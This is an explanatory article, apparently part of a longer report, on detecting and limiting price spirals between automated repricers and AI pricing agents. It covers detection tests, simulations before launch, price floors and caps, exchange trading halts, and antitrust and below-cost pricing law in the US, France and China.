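Falling costs are harder to recognise from prices alone. If the unit cost drops from $12 to $10.80 and the price from $20 to $18, the price has fallen by 10% but the margin is still 40%. Holt, Igami and Scheidegger (2021), in *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles*, account for costs in petrol prices by subtracting the wholesale price from the retail price. A seller could instead apply the cumulative-sum test to the logarithm of the ratio of net price to unit cost. This logarithm stays the same if cost and price fall by the same percentage,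 and it reaches zero exactly when the margin does.

Price cycles are probably the most common cause of false alarms where sellers use repricers. The early part of a cycle looks just like a spiral and can last for hundreds of cuts, so the seller needs a record of where previous falls ended. If the price has repeatedly recovered from about $14, a fall to $14.50 is less worrying than one to $13.50.

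Too many alarms also make people careless. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers who get constant approval requests start approving them by reflex. They suggest inserting known errors among the real cases and measuring how many the reviewers catch. A seller could test the people who monitor its prices in the same way, by adding a few invented price spirals to their alerts.

### The nudge test

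A seller can learn more from a nudge test, in which it raises a few prices by 1%, gives the rival time to respond, and then lets its own agent take over again.

If both agents charge a fixed multiple of each other's price, a 1% nudge to one seller's price leaves the rival's price 1% higher than it would otherwise have been, and then the seller's own next price as well. The effect never fades, whether prices are rising, falling or steady. If each rule instead gives half its weight to a fixed target, most of the nudge soon disappears. In the earlier example with an $18 target, seller A's price settled at $17.70. A 1% nudge adds 18 cents to that price, and B responds by adding 9 cents to its own. When A's agent takes over again, it sets a price 4 cents above the old level, so about a quarter of the nudge remains. After another round, 1 cent is left.

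If a nudge to the price doesn't fade, neither rule is pulling the price back toward a target. The seller still needs the trend to tell which way the price is heading.

If prices are already falling, the raised prices will fall too, so the seller has to compare them with the prices of similar products it left alone. If prices normally vary by 3% a round, the seller needs about 125 products with raised prices and 125 untouched ones to distinguish a 1% difference from a 0.25% one with reasonable confidence. With variation of 0.5%, four of each are enough.

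Nobody seems to have published a trial of this test on competing repricers. The closest evidence comes from the skipped price resets in Musolff's study of Amazon. When a reset went ahead, competitors matched about a sixth of the rise on average, which suggests that many of them weren't following that seller at all.

Research on tipping points uses a similar idea. As a lake or a climate system approaches a sudden shift, it should recover more slowly from small disturbances, so each measurement becomes more like the previous one. In theory, this pattern in past data can warn of a collapse without a nudge. *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions* lists studies from 2014 to 2017 on many kinds of systems. Most of the studies found significant warning signals, but a few did not.

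Warning signs have been less reliable in market prices. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, examined five US and European stock indices and found no critical slowing down before major crashes. Prices did become more variable beforehand, but seven of the 16 strong increases in variability in 115 years of the Dow Jones index were false alarms. When a crisis did follow, it came three months to five years later.

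These general statistics are even less suitable for a spiral between two percentage rules. Once both rules are running, the price falls by the same percentage every round, starting with the first, so there is no tipping point left to approach and the price changes needn't become more variable. A direct test for a downward trend is a better choice.

### Testing before launch

Testers can find some dangerous combinations before an agent controls any real prices. Replaying past data can reveal faults such as a missing price floor or coupon codes that add up to more than the margin. A replay can't show how rivals would react, so it is more useful if the tester replaces the recorded rival with a simple rule fitted to that rival's past responses.

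A simulation lets the agents react to one another. Copies of the new agent are the easiest opponents to set up, but Bichler and colleagues found that prices depended on both an agent's design and its competitors, so the test should include the crude repricers that many sellers use. If the seller has a discount agent, it should run in the simulation too.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents free software for simulating markets in which agents represent both businesses and customers. The agents search, exchange messages, make offers and pay, and simple rule-based agents can take part alongside language models. In the published experiments, which used invented restaurants and contractors, buyers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. Responding quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Such a simulation could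 therefore miss a price war that would happen if buyers compared more offers.

Simulations can also vary the wording of the prompt. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, propose "linguistic stress tests", which repeat a simulation with differently worded instructions. In their experiment, two firms run by Google's Gemini chose how much of two products to make. The firms had divided the market between them after two rounds when the prompt was about efficiency, but took five rounds to divide it only partly when the prompt was about dominating the competition. Ten rounds with each prompt are very little evidence, and the experiment didn't test for falling prices. Still, repeating a simulation with several prompts takes little effort.

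Reid and colleagues advise starting the simulation with a few agents and a limited set of actions, then gradually making it more realistic. They also recommend adding faults, such as delayed or contradictory data. They suggest that the rules of a shared market should require different companies to test their agents together in a common environment. If the marketplace ran these tests itself, competitors might not have to show each other their pricing rules.

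The next step is to run the agent on live data without authority to change prices. It records what it would have charged while the old method continues to set prices. This is a good way to find errors in data feeds and cost figures. But rivals respond to the prices that buyers see, so this test, like a replay, can't show how rivals would react to the agent's prices.

Only a trial with real prices can show how real rivals respond. The seller can limit the risk by choosing a few products with little stock and setting an automatic stop. With 50 units that cost $12 each, the seller would lose only about $600 in goods even if the price fell close to zero. The trial also has to last long enough. If the rival in the $20 example updated its price only once a day, the price would still be $16.18 after a week, above both unit cost and break-even. A seller who judged the trial by its final price would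 approve the agent, even though the trend would put the price below cost ten days later.

### Evidence that detectors work

No detector appears to have been validated on real price spirals. The delays in the table were calculated for well-behaved random data, not measured on actual prices.

The closest thing to a validated detector is one for price cycles. Holt and colleagues had research assistants judge by eye whether almost 70,000 quarterly price records from petrol stations showed cycles, then checked how well ten automatic methods agreed with those judgments. Some of the methods resemble the first signal above. One looks for a negative median price change, and another checks whether price falls last longer than rises.

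Most methods were at least about 90% accurate in Western Australia and at least about 80% accurate in New South Wales. In Germany, where the cycles are subtler, three of the four older methods failed to detect them, although the assistants had unanimously seen cycles in 40% of the records. More flexible methods reached 71% to 80% accuracy. A detector that works well in one market can fail in another, so a spiral detector would need testing on the kind of products it is meant to protect.

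Such tests are difficult because so few spirals are known. The RepricerExpress incident was probably a software fault, *The Making of a Fly* went up in price, and the bankruptcies in *Agent Bazaar* took place in a simulation. Reid and colleagues note that public databases capture mostly the dramatic failures of AI agents, partly because companies worry about their reputations. A seller who lost money for one night and fixed the settings the next morning has little reason to report it.

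Sellers can test a detector by running it on a year of their own price history, which would show how many false alarms to expect. They can then add artificial declines of 1%, 3% and 5% a round to the same history to see how far the price falls before the alarm goes off.

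## Limits that stop a price spiral, and what they cost

An alarm alerts the seller to a falling price but doesn't stop the fall. To stop it, sellers can add limits at several points in the loop. Most of these limits lose the seller some sales, and several only delay the fall.

### A floor at the checkout

The most dependable limit is a price floor, a minimum price after all coupons that the checkout enforces. In the earlier example, where a product costs $50 per unit, two 15% codes cut the $60 list price to $43.35. A checkout with a $51 floor would accept the first code and refuse the second, regardless of what the agents had decided.

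The check against selling below cost should run in software the agents can't change. RepricerExpress's minimum prices were part of the system that failed, and language models in the bargaining experiments sometimes sold below cost despite instructions to reject such deals. If the cost figure is missing, the checkout should block the sale instead of treating the cost as zero.

A price floor also fails if it is based on the wrong cost. Suppose a seller sets the floor at the $12 it pays for an item and forgets that the marketplace keeps 15% of the price. The seller then loses $1.80 on every sale at the floor, and would need a floor of $12 ÷ 0.85 = $14.12 to break even. Refunds and store credits, a problem in Anthropic's office shop, need a separate limit because a checkout floor doesn't apply after the sale.

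A floor at unit cost blocks only sales that would lose money, but a higher floor can also block sales that would help cover fixed costs. Each console store in the first example has a unit cost of $150 and fixed costs of $5,000 a month. If one store drops to $155 and the other has a floor at its $160 break-even price, the second store sells nothing and loses the full $5,000. If it matched $155 and sold 500 consoles, it would lose only $2,500. It is therefore better to use the break-even price to trigger an alert than to set the floor.

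Even a floor at unit cost is too strict for goods about to expire. A bakery has already paid for the bread on its shelves, so at closing time almost any price is better than throwing it away. The seller can exempt such goods, ideally with an end date so nobody forgets to restore the floor.

### One owner for the net price

A single owner, whether a person or a program, can choose the net price first and then decide how to present it. A $90 net price could be shown as a $90 list price or a $100 list price with 10% off. Setting prices this way prevents the loop inside one firm and the mistake of matching a list price to a rival's discounted price. It doesn't stop two firms from undercutting each other's net prices.

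Giving one agent control of both prices and discounts also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Anthropic's Claudius had that control and still sold at a loss. It may matter more that agents share a goal, such as the total profit that Zhao and Berman's separate algorithms learned from.

The cost depends on whether the firm keeps its personalised coupons. A firm that abolished them to get one simple price would give up gains like those of the home decor retailer.

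Sometimes the second owner is another company, such as a delivery platform. A price floor in the merchant's own software is useless if the platform sets the final price. The Chinese news site Huanqiu describes a Beijing takeaway seller, Mr Wang, whose braised pork meal normally sold for 28 yuan and cost about 15.8 yuan to make. After the delivery platform put the meal into a group promotion, Wang received 9.9 yuan per order and lost more than 5,000 yuan on about 1,000 orders in ten days. Beijing's market regulator found that once merchants had authorised some platforms to run their shop pages, those platforms could change prices and add promotions without asking again.

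### Caps on the size and frequency of changes

A cap slows the fall in price but doesn't change where the price ends up. The table shows the earlier example of two repricers, with a $20 starting price and a $12 unit cost, when only A, which undercuts B by 2%, has a cap.

| Limit on A | When B's price drops below $12 |
|---|---|
| None | After 4 h 15 min |
| Cuts of at most 1% per 15-minute round | After 12 h 30 min |
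| At most 5% below the day's opening price | On day 10 |
| One price change a day | On day 17 |

Capping one seller is enough to slow a price spiral between two sellers. If a third seller without a cap joins, the original uncapped seller can follow the new seller's prices down instead.

The cap should apply only to cuts. If A also had to limit its increases to 5% a day, returning from $12 to $20 would take 11 days. A maximum price protects better against runaway increases like those of *The Making of a Fly*.

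In the price-test example, two firms each sell 50 units a day at equal prices, and a firm that charges $1 more than its rival sells only 20. If the rival cuts from $20 to $19 and a limit on the number of cuts makes the firm wait a day to respond, it earns $160 that day before fixed costs, instead of the $350 it would earn by matching the cut. A limit of 5% a day on the size of cuts would let it match $19 at once, so that limit costs the firm less in this example.

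Stacy Mitchell, an antitrust advocate writing in Washington Monthly, wants the law to limit all sellers to one price change a day. An early version of a Maryland bill on grocery prices included such a limit, but legislators removed it. Mitchell worries that instant reactions keep prices high because they leave a challenger little to gain from a discount. In the example, cutting to $19 earns a firm an extra $160 if the rival takes a day to respond, but less than $2 if the rival takes 15 minutes. A legal limit would slow a spiral but give sellers more reason to make the first cut.

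### A pause that calls a person

When an alarm goes off, software can suspend the agent until a person has looked at the price. The price during the pause matters most. If it has fallen to $11 and the software freezes it there, orders keep coming in at $11. Returning to the last price before the fall is usually safer, and if an item is on sale for a penny, the software should stop selling it.

The cost of a pause depends on how quickly someone responds. The RepricerExpress failure happened on a Friday evening. If a pause began at 8 p.m. that day and nobody checked until 9 a.m. on Monday, the shop would stay at the old price for 61 hours. Using the figures from the price-test example, with a rival $1 cheaper, a false alarm would cost about $480 for one product.

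Before restarting the agent, the person also has to change its rule, for example by adding an anchor, or the fall will start again.

### Ignoring rivals who price below cost

A pricing agent can also ignore very low competitor prices. This protects it from a rival's typing error or clearance sale, and from a merchant who lowers prices to trick other sellers' repricers. Sellers rarely know a rival's costs, so in practice the agent ignores any price below its own seller's unit cost.

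In the two-repricer example, the rule makes A stop following B when B's price drops below $12 in round 17. If A then returns to $20, B follows to $19.80 and the fall begins again. This creates a price cycle of a little over four hours, much like the one that resetting rules are designed to produce. A is still better off than in a collapse.

A seller loses no profitable sales by ignoring rivals' prices below its own unit cost. A higher threshold is riskier, because a seller with little cash could go bankrupt while refusing to match a rival, as a stabilising firm in *Agent Bazaar* could. If a rival can permanently supply the product for less, no pricing rule will help, and the seller has to lower its own costs or stop selling the product.

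### Why stock exchanges can halt a fall and shops can't

At the time of the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US stock exchanges had a rule that would halt trading across the market if the Dow Jones index fell about 10%. The index fell just over 9%, so trading continued. A smaller safeguard worked at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where software stopped trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. The contract's price steadied and began to recover soon after trading resumed. Many individual shares kept falling, and some traded for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before the crash.

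Regulators then approved new trading halts. For individual shares, a system called Limit Up–Limit Down calculates the average price over the previous five minutes and blocks trades too far above or below it. If the best available price stays at the edge of the permitted range for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops on every US exchange. The market-wide halts now depend on how far the S&P 500 index has fallen since the previous day's close. The last column applies the same thresholds to the two-repricer example, with $20 as the previous day's price.

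| Type of halt | Threshold | Length | In the $20 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share, large company | 5% from the recent average | 5 min | Never |
| One share, most other companies | 10% from the recent average | 5 min | Never |
| Whole market, level 1 | 7% below the previous close | 15 min | After 45 min |
| Whole market, level 2 | 13% below the previous close | 15 min | After 1 h 15 min |
| Whole market, level 3 | 20% below the previous close | Rest of the day | After 2 h |

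The percentage limits for individual shares apply during most of the trading day to shares above $3. They never stop the spiral because the price falls by only 3% every 15 minutes, and the average it is compared with falls too. A shop that copies this idea should therefore compare today's price with yesterday's, not with the price a few minutes ago.

Exchange halts also have drawbacks. On August 24, 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, an average of almost three pauses each, which means many prices hadn't settled when trading resumed.

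An exchange halt works mainly because it applies to everyone. Nobody can buy the share elsewhere during the pause, so no seller loses business to another. A shop can suspend only its own agent, while its rivals keep selling. A marketplace could freeze every offer for one product on its own site, but not on other sites. Sellers could stop the whole market only by agreeing to pause together, which would probably break competition law.

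### When a floor becomes price-fixing

A seller may set a floor for its own prices, but competing sellers who agree on a floor are fixing prices, even if they only want to stay in business. Sethi explains in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that US law treats express price agreements between competitors as unlawful per se, so a court won't weigh their possible benefits. In 1940 the Supreme Court applied this rule to oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from collapsing, and it included "stabilizing" a price in its list of illegal purposes.

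Sellers who keep prices high just by watching each other, without agreeing, don't break this rule. Sethi gives two reasons why courts tolerate this practice. Similar prices are weak evidence of an agreement, because firms may be responding independently to the same conditions. And a court could prevent it only by setting prices itself or restricting public information about them.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that competitors don't make an agreement merely by subscribing to the same price-recommendation service, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Under that ruling, two sellers who separately buy the same repricer and leave its default floor unchanged are probably safe, but they are not safe if they phone each other to confirm the setting.

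Sethi wants courts to go further and treat some pricing algorithms as a form of agreement. Experts would inspect an algorithm's code for rules that coordinate prices with rivals, or run it in a simulation to see whether it rewards rivals' high prices and punishes low ones. A price floor based on a seller's own costs should pass this test, because it would not depend on what rivals did. A resetting rule that raises prices to encourage rivals to follow would be much harder to defend.

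### The case against Amazon

A seller can also avoid starting a price war by matching rivals' prices and never undercutting them. But instant matching removes a rival's reason to lower prices. In the price-test example, a firm that cuts from $20 to $19 earns $560 a day before fixed costs if its rival stays at $20, but only $350 if the rival matches at once. The firm earned $400 before the cut.

The FTC alleges Amazon has used this effect deliberately. According to its complaint, Jeff Wilke, then a senior Amazon executive, conceived an algorithm that copies rivals' price changes to the penny, up or down, but never undercuts them. Wilke allegedly predicted that "prices will go up". The FTC also alleges that the policy helped lead Walmart to limit a 2017 discount on online orders collected in store. Walmart reportedly discounted hundreds of thousands fewer products than planned.

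Matching can still produce a spiral if the rival insists on being cheaper. In 2019, the retailer Zulily promised prices below Amazon's. The FTC says that Amazon matched Zulily's cuts, that Zulily then cut further, and that the "continuous price spirals" ended when Zulily dropped the products.

The suit covers two other algorithms. One removes a seller's offer from the most visible spot on Amazon if Amazon finds a lower price elsewhere. The FTC says this leads sellers to raise their prices on other sites. The other, Project Nessie, allegedly predicted when rivals would follow a price increase and raised prices on those products. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the FTC alleges that in April 2018 Nessie set the prices of more than eight million items that customers bought, for a total of almost $194 million. Amazon allegedly paused Nessie in 2019.

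Amazon denies the allegations, and no court has decided whether they are true. In September 2024, Judge John Chun let the federal claims proceed but dismissed some of the states' claims. According to Fortune (2024), Amazon pointed out that the judge had to assume at that stage that the alleged facts were true. Washington Monthly calls the ruling the first to accept that tracking and responding to rivals' prices can violate the Sherman Act even without collusion. According to Sethi, the court treated Project Nessie differently, as the conduct of a single company, which the FTC can challenge only under the FTC Act and with evidence of anticompetitive intent.

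Chun will hear the case in Seattle without a jury. Law360 reports in *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* that the trial is due to start on March 29, 2027, although the two sides have argued over whether to postpone it. Both sides filed their last answers to each other's pretrial requests on November 25, 2026, with replies due on December 23, according to Rhodes (2026) in *Price Fixing*. The FTC and the states put the harm to US consumers at more than $11 billion a year, while Amazon says its pricing rules are about customer trust. Tech Policy Press notes that the court will consider remedies in separate proceedings, so even a victory for the FTC wouldn't change Amazon's algorithms immediately.

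### Laws on selling below cost

A law can set a price floor for all sellers at once, which sellers may not do by agreement. France bans retailers from reselling goods below their purchase price, with exceptions such as perishable and end-of-season goods. California bans selling below cost only when the purpose is to injure competitors or destroy competition, so its law is poorly suited to two repricers that undercut each other automatically. Even a general ban leaves sellers nothing to cover fixed costs if prices settle at the legal minimum, and buyers lose some bargains.

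China has recently focused on platforms that push sellers' prices down. Its revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which took effect on October 15, 2025, bars platforms from forcing merchants, directly or in disguised form, to sell below cost (Zhong and Yi, *中国修改反不正当竞争法，2025 年 10 月 15 日起施行*).

Two sets of regulations add detail. The first, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), governs platforms' own rules and took effect on February 1, 2026. It repeats the ban on forced below-cost sales and also covers social networks and livestreaming services that host sales. But it doesn't count an agreement negotiated individually with one merchant as a platform rule, so some special promotions could fall outside these regulations.

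The second set, on platform pricing, took effect on April 10, 2026, and deals directly with pricing agents. Under Article 5, a platform may not force merchants to use systems that automatically follow or reduce prices, according to PPC Land. It also may not pressure merchants on pricing by raising their fees, cutting their traffic or lowering their search ranking. There is an exception for platforms whose business model relies on unified pricing. Article 16 bars platforms and merchants from using algorithms, data or platform rules to collude on prices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation rules on internet platform pricing behaviour*.

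Enforcement of the pricing rules has only begun. The day before they took effect, regulators said they had found problems at some platforms, according to CCPIT's *China prepares for new online platform price rules* (2026). A commentator in Jiemian News' *China moves to rein in algorithmic pricing with new platform rules* warned that platforms might meet the disclosure requirements while withholding information that affects prices.

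These rules would help a merchant like Wang, whose platform imposed the discount, but they do much less for two merchants who each choose to turn on a repricer. Yicai Global's *China Brings Out New Measures to Regulate Price Competition Among Internet Platforms* reports that the pricing rules also prohibit predatory pricing by merchants. Merchants whose repricers undercut each other usually don't plan to drive out rivals, though, so they still have to set their own price floors.
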